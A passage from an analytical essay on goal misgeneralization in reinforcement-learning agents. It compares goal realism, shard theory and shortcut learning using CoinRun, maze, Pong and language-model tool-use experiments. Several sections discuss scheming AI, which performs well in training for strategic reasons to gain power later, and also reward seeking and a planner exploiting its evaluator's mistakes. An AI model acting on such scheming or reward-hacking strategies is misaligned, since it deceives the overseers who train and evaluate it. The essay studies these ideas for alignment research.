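You could try to save the original argument by saying that goals are more fundamental than behavior, a view Belrose and Pope call "goal realism". If training gives the system a goal and the goal explains its behavior, perhaps you should count goals instead of functions. Belrose and Pope defend "goal reductionism", on which an AI learns a collection of heuristics triggered by context, and people may or may not choose to describe the resulting behavior as pursuing a goal.

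They attack a narrower view than realism in general. They illustrate it with the goal slot and quote Carlsmith's account of it, but he is describing a picture found in "some analyses" and doubts it himself. He imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks in a desert for a million years in return for billions of dollars to give away. While the altruist works, a machine adjusts his brain to reinforce good stacking. If goals sat in a separate slot, the machine would improve his stacking and leave his altruism untouched. Carlsmith finds it more plausible that the altruist would come to love bricks.

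Belrose and Pope argue that training is unlikely to produce goal slots because they are inefficient. They quote Beren Millidge, who observes that a system able to serve any goal has to retain information irrelevant to its current goal in case another goal requires it. It also can't specialize by exploiting the structure of one task. A network trained end to end on a single task can discard irrelevant information and specialize.

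This argument is persuasive for CoinRun, where the reward never changed and the ability to pursue anything else would have been useless. But it shows only that *exchangeable* goals take a lot of resources. A maze network could represent one permanent destination and work out routes to it, which would meet Ngo and colleagues' standard for a goal. The argument is also weaker for a large system that people want to use for many tasks. Carlsmith expects such systems to need some kind of reusable reasoning about means and ends, because a fixed set of heuristics won't adapt well enough.

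### The hospital planner

Belrose and Pope think that realism fails even for systems with an explicit objective and a search. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes several plans for an operation, a classifier estimates how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. Such a system seems to satisfy Hubinger and colleagues' definition, yet "it wants to avoid lawsuits" may be a poor description of it.

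The system's choice of plan depends on both the classifier and what the language model tends to propose. If the system considers an enormous number of plans, it will find ones that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as telling staff to clean the operating room constantly and never perform the surgery. Belrose and Pope don't expect it to find a plan to blackmail the hospital into canceling all operations. The classifier learned to distinguish risky from safe plans in past medical records, so there is no reason to expect it to give blackmail an extreme score.

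The example shows that you can't predict a system's behavior from the name people give its inner objective. It is weaker evidence against realism itself, because the system minimizes the classifier's score, and someone who knew this could predict the endless cleaning. Belrose and Pope predict it by reasoning about the system's internal parts, which is what a realist would recommend.

In the discussion of the essay, one critic replied that enough search can take a system far from its original habits. The critic's example was AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, which started from random moves and reached superhuman play through search. The difference is probably that game results kept correcting AlphaZero's evaluations, whereas nothing corrects the hospital's classifier when it rates an absurd plan as safe. The planner example therefore shows the danger of search with a poor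 objective. It applies to small policies only if they score options internally, and the CoinRun experiments don't settle whether they do.

### Fodor's frog

Belrose and Pope also argue that no inner goal has content precise enough to settle whether, for example, a frog snapping at a fly is aiming at flies or at small black dots. The example comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Where frogs live, small black dots are often flies, so a frog that aims at black dots eats as well as one that aims at flies, and natural selection can't favor either. Fodor believed there had to be a fact about which one the frog aims at, and he attacked the theory of natural selection for being unable to explain it. Belrose and Pope side with another philosopher, Alex Rosenberg, who rejects Fodor's assumption. On their view, evolution only has to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely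 to encounter, and training only has to produce AIs that do the same.

The coin and the end of the level are like the fly and the dot, except that researchers can easily separate them. *Scheming AIs* describes a similar case, in which a model gets reward for collecting gold coins and never sees any other gold object. Training can't penalize the model for pursuing gold things in general, however strongly it selects for reward. It could if some levels put a gold cupcake within easier reach than the coins.

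Experiments of this kind reduce the ambiguity but may not remove it. If a frog snaps at dots, you can still say that it aims at flies and mistakes the dots for them. If nothing in its brain responds differently to flies and dots, there is probably no fact about which it aims at. Realists can accept this, because a structure can be real and cause behavior without having a precise meaning. This example therefore counts against goals with exact contents, but not against inner goals in general.

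Rosenberg's answer is also less reassuring than it sounds, because it covers only the situations a system is likely to encounter. The CoinRun agent behaved well in those situations until someone moved the coin. A critic in the discussion made a similar point about falling birth rates, and Hubinger and colleagues use the decision not to have children as a possible example of human goals departing from what evolution selected for.

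Belrose and Pope say that reductionism makes goals easy to predict, because you can look at what behavior the training data illustrates. In CoinRun, successful runs illustrated getting the coin and reaching the end equally well. Belrose and Pope list as an open question which of several such patterns will prevail in unfamiliar situations, but predicting goal misgeneralization requires knowing the answer.

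### Whether goals or behavior come first

Belrose and Pope argue more generally, in a footnote, that an agent's goal can't change without changing its behavior in some possible situation, which suggests that behavior is more basic than goals. A realist about goals can accept this premise without concluding that behavior is more basic. A network's weights determine how it responds to every possible picture, including those nobody will ever show it. The explanation for all those responses is therefore inside the network, and a goal could be part of it.

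They concede that someone could reduce goals to brain states without going through behavior, and a critic in the discussion likewise denied that reductionism in general supports their version of it. You can believe goals consist of simpler things without believing they are only summaries of what a system does. Another critic argued that some change in a person's brain would make them coherently pursue something else, whether or not the brain contains anything as tidy as a goal slot.

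Many of the other replies were about counting. Steven Byrnes, drawing on a reply by Hubinger, argued that counting and simplicity are equivalent, because a simple solution constrains less of a network and so more settings of the weights produce it. On his account, the parody fails because a proper count would favor the simple rule for addition over a jumble of wrong answers.

Another participant supported Belrose and Pope by pointing out that the CoinRun agent learned to seek the coin once a few training levels had it displaced, although countless stranger policies would also have fit those levels. This is good evidence against treating every goal that fits the training data as equally likely. But it doesn't favor reductionism, because a realist who expects training to produce simple goals would predict the same result. Byrnes added that a schemer would perform well in training whatever its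 goal, because it would give the right answers for strategic reasons, and that a CoinRun policy is far from capable of this. The coin experiments are therefore weak evidence about how likely scheming is in systems capable of it.

### How the task affects the answer

Hubinger and colleagues offer a simple model of when training should produce search and when it should produce heuristics. Training has optimization power P, measured in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. It uses f(x) bits to build a network that can do x bits of its own search in each situation. The remaining bits tune the network's heuristics and are divided among N kinds of situation, each requiring a completely different policy. The total optimization power for each situation is then (P − f(x))/N + x.

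Another bit of internal search is therefore worth building if it takes fewer than N bits to build, where N is the number of kinds of situation. If it takes 50, for example, it is worthwhile with 100 kinds of situation but not with 10. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model makes many questionable assumptions, but the model gives a plausible reason to expect heuristics on narrow tasks and search on very varied ones.

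Running right and jumping over obstacles works in nearly all of CoinRun's 100,000 training levels, so N is close to 1. Mazes are a better candidate for search, because each one needs its own route and a general method for finding routes is much shorter than a list of every turn. Hubinger and colleagues also expect memory to make search easier to learn, because a network can then save intermediate results. Without memory, the network has to complete any search between seeing the picture and choosing a move. Researchers have found channels in a maze-solving network that track the cheese, but an agent can track an object without planning a route to it.

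Ngo and colleagues expect internally represented goals to become much more extensive as developers build networks that plan better. Scheming would require a great deal of goal-directed planning, which Carlsmith illustrates with AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. AlphaStar adapts flexibly enough to win but is brittle in other ways. To be a schemer, it would have to win because it had calculated that winning in training would bring it power afterward.

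Carlsmith describes a skeptic who says of a successful network only that "it's a policy" and declines to predict what it will do in new situations. This view is defensible for the CoinRun agent, since explaining its known behavior doesn't require anything more. Someone who believes that a system is scheming can't take this view, because that belief is about the calculations inside the system.

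## Contextual heuristics and shards

People who think that agents like the CoinRun agent have learned contextual heuristics can explain why it learned to run right, which just calling the network "a policy" doesn't do. Their explanation starts with what reward does during training.

### What reward does to a network

The CoinRun network never receives the reward. Only the learning algorithm does, and it uses the reward to adjust the network's weights. A common algorithm for these games is proximal policy optimization, or PPO, which works roughly like this:

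1. The network starts with random weights, so the character blunders about and only occasionally reaches a coin.
2. For each move, the algorithm estimates an advantage, A = Q − V. V is the future reward expected before the move, and Q is the future reward expected once the character has made it. If V is 4 and Q is 7, the advantage is 3.
3. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make moves with a positive advantage more probable and moves with a negative advantage less probable. PPO discourages large changes in any one round, because they can make training unstable.
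4. The same weights process every image, so a change that makes jumping more probable at one obstacle also tends to make it more probable at similar ones.

These steps don't give the network any information about what the reward was for. Turner (2022) therefore argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" and that it's usually a mistake to treat it as a measure of how good each outcome is. In the essay's example, you eat pizza with friends and the taste triggers reward in your brain, which makes the thoughts and decisions that led to it more likely in similar situations. These don't have to be about reward, and might include the thought that the pizza shop is nearby or a habit of taking a bite when the slice is close to your mouth.

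The essay originally said that reward strengthens the computations that came before it. Turner withdrew this as a general claim in November 2022, and the essay now says that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. The correction matters because an update changes whichever weights would make the rewarded move more probable, even if they played no part in choosing it. A weak response to coins could grow this way even if the character reached its first coins by luck.

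### Moving right and moving toward the coin

In the training levels, a rewarded run consists mostly of moves to the right, which also bring the character closer to the coin. Training can therefore strengthen both a tendency to move right and a tendency to approach the coin. Turner makes the more general point that if an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selecting for reward selects for reaching red objects as strongly as for reaching the goal.

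This explains why the unwanted tendency could grow, but not why it became stronger than a response to the coin. If, as Koch and colleagues suggest, a position is easier to learn than an object, the tendency to run right would develop sooner. The advantage calculation may explain why it would then stay stronger. Once running right nearly always gets the coin, the critic predicts the coin's reward, so the advantages shrink and do little to strengthen a response to the coin itself.

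When a coin is displaced, a character that runs past it gets less reward than the critic expected, while one that happens to turn toward it gets more. This fits the finding that displacing a small percentage of coins can prevent the failure, but confirming the explanation would require measurements during training.

### Whether agents seek reward

The essay is mainly an argument against the belief that a capable agent trained with reward will end up seeking reward for its own sake. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. The presses strengthen its habits of spotting trash and picking it up. Even if the robot later works out what the button does, it has no habit of acting to get the button pressed,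 so it has no obvious reason to seize the button.

Some mathematical results seem to imply the opposite. The value iteration algorithm, for example, keeps a table of how much reward can follow from each state. It repeatedly updates each entry using the entries for neighboring states, so a large reward far away eventually raises the value of every state that leads to it. An agent that follows the finished table gets as much reward as possible. Turner replies that the conditions for such guarantees don't hold in the real world, where an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. If they did hold, a person's own learning could force them to travel across the world for cocaine.

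CoinRun can't test this claim because it has no button to seize, and the agent can get reward only by touching the coin. Shah and colleagues' world of colored spheres is slightly more informative. The agent there could observe its running penalty but still followed the anti-expert. An agent that sought reward and understood the penalty would have stopped following it.

One critic of the essay objects that even this kind of training could produce a network that runs its own learning algorithm and uses it to pursue reward. That is possible in principle, but it is unrealistic for the original CoinRun agent, which has no memory and so can't carry anything it learns from one step to the next. Turner no longer applies one supporting argument to language models, which have already learned about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins. A maze network that starts from random weights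 has no such knowledge.

### From reinforcement to shards

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope built a theory of human values on this account of learning. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, explains that a shard is an influence on decisions, formed by past reward, that is active in certain contexts. For example, seeing a friend smile triggers reward in your brain. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke, and you become more inclined to think that way in similar situations.

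Turner and Pope describe shards as bidding against each other. When a person's juice shard is active, it favors plans that the person expects to lead to juice. Other shards favor other plans, and the person has to settle on a coherent one. One reader compared this to the brain of the lamprey, a parasitic fish. Different regions specialize in behaviors such as tracking prey or fleeing predators, and each sends a signal whose strength depends on the circumstances. Another region lets only the strongest signal through to the muscles.

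Small game-playing networks may have no world model with which to compare plans. Any shards in them would probably have to influence moves directly, for example by making moves along the route to the cheese more probable when it is close.

### Rules, competing goals and no goals

People sometimes confuse shard theory with the claim that an agent follows fixed rules or the claim that it has no goals. The three views have different implications for a maze agent at a fork where one path leads to the cheese and the other to the top-right corner.

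If the agent follows a fixed rule, such as "turn right when there is a wall on the left", its choice of turn doesn't depend on where the paths lead. The agent will go wrong as soon as the cue no longer indicates the way to the destination.

According to shard theory, the agent has several goals, and the context determines how much each one influences its behavior. It might head for the cheese when the cheese is near and for the corner otherwise. In either case, the agent should be able to find a route to its goal in a maze it has never seen.

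Belrose and Pope come close to denying that the agent has any goals. Someone who fully denies it would say the agent is just a network that outputs moves. You can't predict the agent's path from that description without adding something about what the network has learned.

Shard theory is therefore compatible with the view that these agents have goals. It only denies that they must have a single goal that is always active. Readers may think it denies goals altogether because Pope helped develop shard theory and also coauthored the attack on goal realism, and because some of Turner's illustrations look like fixed rules, such as grabbing trash when it appears near the center of the robot's view.

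The line between rules and goals isn't sharp either. Carlsmith uses "sphex-ish", after a digger wasp, for systems that seem to pursue a goal but stop promoting it if their circumstances change a little. Such systems can still be very capable. A bond trader with the right rules of thumb will often do better than one who reasons explicitly about every trade, although the same rules might fail in trading crypto. Carlsmith expects pressure to perform quickly in a narrow range of situations to favor such heuristics, and CoinRun's range is very narrow.

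### The top-right region

Turner's best argument for competing goals comes from a variant of the cheese experiment. Langosco and colleagues trained several maze agents, including one for which the cheese could be anywhere in a five-by-five region at the top right instead of always in the corner.

When the cheese is always in the corner, two goals fit the training equally well, and the network can be said to have learned the wrong one. This explanation doesn't work when the cheese can be anywhere in a larger top-right region, because "go to the top-right region" does not earn full reward in training. An agent that goes to the region and stops there will usually miss the cheese and get nothing.

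When the researchers put the cheese away from the top right, the agent went to the cheese in some mazes and headed for the top right in others. This doesn't fit the obvious single goal that would earn full reward in training, which is to go to the cheese wherever it is. Turner concludes that the agent learned more than one goal, and that their relative strength depends on the situation.

The argument is convincing against the idea that the agent's only goal is to reach the region. The trained agent got the cheese in nearly every training level, so something must have guided it over the last few steps. But a single goal with two stages, such as "go to the top right, then find the cheese", would also have earned full reward. Before seeing how the agent behaved in new mazes, Turner had predicted something similar, that it would tend to go to the region and look for cheese more strongly once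 there. However, an agent with the two-stage goal should ignore cheese outside the region, whereas the real agent was more likely to go to such cheese when it was close.

Turner was attacking the view that training first finds the policies that earn the most reward, and that the network's learning biases only break ties. In the discussion that followed, one critic doubted that anyone held this view. If it were true, the critic said, you would expect networks to memorize their training levels.

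Another critic pointed out that an agent influenced by several things may still be maximizing some reward function, including one that fits its training perfectly. Turner agreed that you can nearly always find such a function afterward, but argued that this doesn't help you predict anything. For example, a function could fit every training level but, in all other mazes, give reward only for reaching the bottom-left square. Most functions that fit the training give no reason to expect an agent to go to either the cheese or the top right.

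This reply does not refute someone who expects training to produce simple goals, because that person could also have guessed that the agent would go for the cheese or the top right.

### A policy anyone can read

You can more easily judge whether goal language adds anything when you can read the whole policy. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, trained such a policy with PPO. Their actor is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests, rather than a neural network. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, illustrates a decision tree with a bank that checks whether a customer already has a loan, then their balance, then their age, before approving credit.

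One of their test cases was DistShift, a small grid in which the agent must reach a goal square without stepping into lava. During training, the goal was always in the top-right corner and the lava never moved. The agent saw only a three-by-three patch of squares, and each test in the tree checked whether a particular object was on a particular square of that patch.

The tree solved the level consistently, but it had essentially learned only to keep an empty square on the agent's left, which amounted to following the wall, and to avoid stepping into lava. Marton and colleagues could tell from reading the tree that it hadn't captured the task, and they confirmed this by moving the goal and the lava. In one new layout, the agent followed the wall until it got stuck at the lava. In another, it walked past the goal when it was directly to its left, then got stuck at the lava again. Policies that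 couldn't be read this way also failed, but discovering that would have required well-chosen tests.

During training, "it is heading for the top-right corner" would have been a good description of this agent, but it adds nothing once you have read the tree. The tree's two rules are almost as short, and they explain why the agent walks past a goal right next to it. An instrumentalist should prefer the rules because they predict more, and a realist would find nothing in them that represents a destination.

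The case for goal language is better with a second tree, which Marton and colleagues trained with the goal and the lava in random positions. It reached the goal in the changed layouts where the first tree had failed. This tree has seven tests, and four of them check for the goal:

- If the goal is directly to the left or right, the agent turns toward it.
- Otherwise, if there is a wall two squares ahead, the agent normally turns left. It moves forward instead if the goal is directly ahead, or if the goal is diagonally ahead on the right and there is no lava beside the agent on that side.
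- If there is no wall two squares ahead, the agent moves forward, unless there is lava directly in front of it, in which case it turns right.

"It is looking for the goal" is a useful summary of these rules, and you could use it to predict where the agent would end up without tracing every step, but the rules themselves are a better guide to unfamiliar cases. For example, in a large empty room with the goal far from any wall, the rules could send the agent around the edge forever, because it turns left whenever it gets close to a wall and never notices anything more than a couple of squares away. Someone who believed it was searching for the goal would expect it to try the middle of the room eventually.

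The example is weaker evidence about what neural networks learn. A tree of this kind can contain only rules like these, the first tree was trained on a single layout, and an agent that sees only nine squares can't head for a distant goal. The maze network sees the whole maze, so it could have learned something that this tree could not. DistShift does show that an agent can reliably reach a place in training, and move capably elsewhere for a while, without representing that place.

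### What kind of thing a shard is

The lava rule also shows how loose the idea of a shard can be. The rule is just a fixed response, but it seems to count as a shard because it influences decisions in one context and reward strengthened it. One critic of Turner's maze argument asked whether a shard is a policy, a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) that applies only in some contexts, or something else. Without an answer, it's hard to tell whether shard theory contradicts more familiar accounts of goals, since shards might be small agents that take turns being active, each with an ordinary utility function.

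Turner agreed that the theory needs more precision but replied that a prediction can be clear enough to check even if the reasoning behind it is informal. Turner has also described one shard-like thing more concretely. The maze network's "cheese-seeking motivation" is the part of its computation that draws the agent toward a certain place, which moves with the cheese if there is any. This description excludes the lava rule, which doesn't draw the agent toward any place. Researchers can also use it to decide what to look for inside a network. A realist about goals could accept this kind of shard because it is an internal structure that tracks a target and causes behavior.

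### Whether shards could fit anything

If an agent walks in circles, you can say that it has a circling shard. With enough shards, each active in the right contexts, you could fit any behavior. This is a serious problem when shard theory is applied to people, because their shards depend on a history of rewards that nobody has recorded. When a reader asked for predictions that could prove the theory wrong, the reply was that the best way to test it is to test its assumptions, such as that the brain does reinforcement learning.

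Researchers can keep a complete record of a game-playing network's training, which limits the shards they can reasonably propose. A shard should correspond to something that regularly accompanied reward. They would have no reason to propose one for the bottom-left corner of the maze, so an agent that kept going there would count against shard theory.

CoinRun is harder to explain in terms of shards. Shah and colleagues' agents did about as well when the coins were invisible, which suggests that they had little or no tendency to approach coins. Yet moving right and approaching the coin both correlated with reward, so you might expect the agents to have a shard for each and to be drawn toward a coin whenever they passed close to one.

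A shard theorist could answer that running right already earned nearly all the reward in CoinRun, so the agent had little chance to develop a response to coins. In the five-by-five maze, reaching the region wasn't enough, and the agent had to learn something about cheese. This explanation can be tested on other agents, which should respond to the intended target mainly when the proxy sometimes failed in training. However, someone who thinks training produces a single goal would predict much the same thing, so a successful test wouldn't favor shards.

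### One complicated goal

A goal that depends on context may be a single, more complicated goal. Suppose the maze agent values cheese at 10 points and discounts it by 10 percent for every step needed to reach it. Cheese two steps away is worth 8.1 points, and cheese twenty steps away about 1.2. If heading for the corner is worth 3 points, the agent will go to the nearby cheese and ignore the distant cheese. It would look as though a cheese shard had switched on, but the agent's values would be the same in both cases.

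The researchers who studied the maze network proposed a function of this kind themselves. It combines a value for being close to the top right, a fixed bonus for reaching the cheese, and a discount for delay, and it assumes the agent doesn't know that getting the cheese ends the game. They doubted that it would match the agent's behavior in detail, but thought it deserved a fair test.

Turner doubts that the network contains any such function, and cites Langosco and colleagues' finding that the actor and critic fit different targets. A critic replied that an agent can act consistently with a function even if the part of the network that supposedly computes it gives different values. Likewise, objects conserve momentum even if they are labeled with the wrong momentum. This is a good reply if a goal is just a useful description of behavior, but it doesn't show that the network has a goal in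 the realist's sense.

Some behavior would be hard to reconcile with a single goal. An agent might head toward the cheese, turn back toward the corner after a few steps although only its position had changed, and then turn toward the cheese again. An agent with fixed values and a constant discount rate shouldn't do this, apart from occasional random moves. The researchers weakly suspected that the maze agent's priorities do shift with its position in this way.

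Even if the agent is consistent, describing it in terms of shards might be simpler. A single function might need a different value for the cheese in each kind of maze, while two competing pulls could produce the same choices with less to specify. Formal models that let an agent switch goals are one way to compare the two descriptions. If both were equally short and accurate, an instrumentalist would have no reason to prefer either, but a realist could still ask whether the network handles the cheese and the corner separately.

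## Whether goal misgeneralization is ordinary shortcut learning

On the shortcut view, "goal misgeneralization" is a dramatic name for an ordinary problem. This view treats CoinRun as another case of a failure that researchers already knew from image classifiers, which take no actions and which people don't generally describe as having goals. Explanations based on goals, heuristics or shards all describe an agent, but the shortcut explanation doesn't need one.

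### The failure in image classifiers

For their paper *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photos deliberately chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier relied on the snow, so it labeled a husky in a snowy field as a wolf. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call this kind of rule a shortcut. A shortcut does well on standard tests but fails when conditions change.

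Standard tests miss shortcuts because of underspecification (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on data like the training data but behave differently in use. If every wolf photo contains snow and no other photo does, a model that detects snow and a model that detects wolves get the same score. Which one training produces depends on the learning algorithm's biases and partly on chance.

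Causal confusion is a related problem in systems that act. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from recordings of a person driving. The network can see a dashboard light that comes on whenever the person brakes, so it can match the recordings by braking when the light is on. But braking causes the light to come on. When the network drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, so it may never brake for a pedestrian.

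CoinRun fits the description of shortcut learning. In every training level, both seeing the coin and being near the right-hand end predicted the reward. The network learned to rely on position, probably because position is easier to learn, and it failed when the coin was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues partly accept this description. They write that CoinRun and the cheese maze underspecify which situations earn reward, and that failure is therefore unavoidable if the learning algorithm's biases don't match the designers' intentions.

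Another of their maze experiments closely resembles a test of an image classifier. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then put it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89 percent of 102 runs. Its choice is explained equally well by a goal of reaching yellow things and by a reliance on color more than shape, which is how people would describe a classifier that grouped the gem with the yellow line.

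### Pong

The best evidence for the shortcut view comes from Pong, a video game in which two players move paddles up and down to return a ball. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) shows that agents can play it well while largely ignoring the ball.

The researchers had built agents whose decisions people can read. One part of the agent lists the objects on the screen, another calculates relations such as the distance between two objects, and a decision tree then picks the move. When they inspected the tree for Pong, they found that it chose moves based on the difference in height between the two paddles.

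This works because the game makes the opponent follow the ball with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues let an agent play at random for 100,000 frames and recorded the positions every ten frames. The heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle were almost perfectly correlated (0.996). The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may have been the more reliable guide.

Ordinary networks that play from the screen image had the same weakness. Pong is played to 21 points, and an agent's score is its points minus the opponent's. The networks averaged 16.4, compared with 14.6 for people and −20.7 for random play. When Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but left it playing, both the networks and the readable agents did about as badly as random play.

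The ball was still visible, and an agent could play using the ball alone. When the researchers left the opponent out of the readable agents' list of objects during training, those agents could play whether or not the opponent was visible.

Importance maps, the usual way to check what a network relies on, would not have revealed this. They highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, and for Pong they highlighted both paddles and the ball, as you would expect for a sensible player. Such maps show that an object matters but not how the network uses it. Langosco and colleagues made similar maps for the CoinRun critic, which highlighted the coin as well as the end wall, even though the coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimates.

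*Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) explains the Pong failure in causal terms. The ball's position determines where the agent's paddle needs to be. The opponent's position is another effect of the ball's position, so it stops being informative once the opponent behaves differently.

Dillies and colleagues' own software made a similar mistake. It works out the rules of a game by fitting equations to recordings, and it produced a rule that the opponent moves at the ball's vertical speed. The opponent actually moves up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it, but the wrong rule is simpler and nearly always fits. They suggest letting the software change the ball's speed to see how the opponent responds. The mistake is good evidence for the shortcut view, because the software receives no reward and has nothing that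 anyone would call a goal.

### Easier games

An agent that fails at a harder version of a game may simply not be good enough. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests agents on versions that should be easier or no harder. In its version of Pong, the opponent stays visible but stands still after returning the ball, which should make it easier to beat.

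The table gives typical scores before and after four such changes for agents trained with three common learning algorithms. In Freeway, the agent moves a chicken across a busy road. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo tries to reach her child while monkeys attack her.

| Change to the game | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after its return | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
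| Freeway: all cars stand still | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Boxing: the agent's boxer is red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |

More than 120 people also each played one of 15 games and then a changed version of it. Average human scores rose in 13 of the games. The agents' scores fell sharply in most games, although IMPALA handled the changes to Pong and Freeway. An algorithm therefore doesn't necessarily rely on a correlation just because it is strong in training.

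Blüml and colleagues take the drops as evidence that agents consistently learn shortcuts. That is probably right in a broad sense, but the four failures in the table have little else in common. In Boxing, the agents seem unable to interpret a recolored picture, much like the CoinRun agent after Langosco and colleagues changed the contrast. In Kangaroo, the problem was the original reward. Delfosse and colleagues point out that punching monkeys yields more reward than rescuing the child, so agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch. That strategy fails when the monkeys are removed.

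People studying goal misgeneralization would put these two failures and the one in CoinRun in three different categories. The word "shortcut" covers all three, so it is less useful for predicting what an agent will do when it fails.

### A language model that searches too much

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, found a shortcut in a language model that could search the web and run Python code. They trained the model with reinforcement learning on 500 factual questions, where searching helps, and 500 math problems, where code helps. In one version of the training, every factual question began with an irrelevant tag that looked like a reference to a web index.

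They then gave the model grade-school math problems with and without the tag. It searched at a rate of 0.9 percent without the tag and 40.1 percent with it. Its accuracy hardly changed (84.4 percent versus 83.0 percent), so anyone who checked only the answers would have missed the problem. The effect disappeared when they penalized the model during training for each tool call that another language model judged unnecessary.

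Attaching code-like tags to the math problems instead produced no comparable increase in unnecessary Python use. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because the model improved on factual questions during training but hardly improved at math, so it had no newly learned skill for the code tags to trigger. Similarly, Langosco and colleagues say goal misgeneralization requires training varied enough to produce robust skills. The evidence is thin because Yang and colleagues trained only one small model, once for each condition.

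They also varied how often searching helped in training examples that contained a cue, which in this test was an instruction about formatting the answer. The model made extra searches when searching helped in at least 80 percent of those examples, but the effect largely vanished at 70 percent. Counterexamples also made the failure much less common in CoinRun, where randomly placing the coin in 2 percent of training levels was enough.

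This model still seems to be trying to answer the question but has picked up a bad habit in how it does so. It would be odd to say that it wants to search. Yet *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, a post that accompanies the paper by Shah and colleagues, counts a very similar case as goal misgeneralization. In that case, Gopher, a DeepMind language model, asked redundant questions after seeing a few examples in its prompt.

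### Why the names differ

Researchers usually describe the Pong failure as a shortcut and the CoinRun failure as a wrong goal, but the choice of term depends partly on who is writing. Delfosse and colleagues use both terms for Pong, and they describe misalignment in game-playing agents as a form of shortcut learning, with CoinRun as an example. Shah and colleagues start from goal misgeneralization and reach a similar view, describing it as one specific kind of robustness failure in learning algorithms.

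The agents seem to use the misleading feature differently. The Pong agent uses the opponent's paddle as evidence of where the ball is, but it still needs to meet the ball, so it arguably has the right target and bad evidence. The CoinRun agent arguably has the wrong target, because it heads for the end of the level instead of the coin.

But you can reverse these descriptions. Perhaps the Pong agent's goal is to keep its paddle level with the opponent's, and the CoinRun agent treats the right-hand end as evidence of where the coin is. The version of Pong with the stationary opponent could help decide which description fits the Pong agent. An agent that aims to match the opponent should move its paddle level with the motionless one and stay there while the ball goes past. A score of −15 is compatible with that, but also with aimless movement, so you would need to measure where the agent puts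 its paddle.

The choice of test also affects whether a failure seems like goal misgeneralization or shortcut learning. An agent looks helpless when its opponent is made invisible, because the test removes the feature it relies on. In CoinRun, moving the coin leaves the right-hand end of the level where it was, so the agent can still head there and looks purposeful. If researchers had only tested CoinRun by changing the colors, they might have called the agent's failures shortcut learning, as they do with classifiers.

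### The reply from dynamics and reward

Langosco and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance to shortcut learning but think that reinforcement learning allows a distinction between capabilities and goals that is hard to make for classifiers. A game has dynamics, which determine what happens after each move, and a reward, which determines which outcomes count as good. They suggest that an agent's capabilities roughly correspond to understanding the dynamics, and its goal to understanding the reward. An agent could learn the dynamics correctly but the reward incorrectly, and would then move skillfully to the wrong place.

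A classifier's label doesn't affect the next photo, so there are no dynamics for it to learn. When it labels a husky in snow as a wolf, you could say it is competently detecting snow or is bad at recognizing dogs, and it's hard to see what evidence would decide between the two descriptions.

The distinction makes sense for an agent like PlaNet, which has one learned part that predicts the effects of actions and another that estimates reward. You could damage either part and leave the other intact. The CoinRun actor has no such parts. It turns an image into probabilities over moves, and its training never required it to predict the next image. The critic estimates reward, but the actor doesn't use its estimates to choose moves.

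You can still apply the distinction without looking inside the agent. CoinRun itself has dynamics and a reward, so you can ask whether the agent's moves would be good ones if the game rewarded something else. If they would, the agent is skilled at something. This works even for a network that represents neither dynamics nor reward, but in that case the distinction only describes how well the agent's behavior fits different rewards and doesn't show that the network learned two separate things.

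The agent's behavior doesn't settle whether it has the wrong goal, because a mistaken belief about how to get the coin could explain the behavior equally well. With PlaNet, you could look for such a belief in the part that predicts the effects of actions, but for the CoinRun actor, the two explanations may describe exactly the same policy.

Langosco and colleagues discuss a related problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behavior. Observing behavior in new situations can rule out some candidate rewards, but others can't be told apart because they make the same behavior optimal in every situation. For example, doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged.

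A more practical way to test the distinction is to retrain the agent. If its skills are separate from its target, it should learn a new target quickly. Armstrong and colleagues' agent provides some support for this, since it got noticeably more coins after retraining for a tiny fraction of its original training time. But it still missed more than a quarter of them, possibly because it lacked the skill. It had spent 200 million steps going right, with little reason to learn how to go back for something on its left.

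Image classifiers can also pass this test. In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) took classifiers that relied on backgrounds and retrained only the final layer, using a small set of images without the misleading correlation. This fixed most of the problem because the earlier layers had already learned to detect the right features. A classifier can therefore also have a useful skill that it applies to the wrong thing, so quick retraining doesn't show that reinforcement learning is special.

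### The reply from harm

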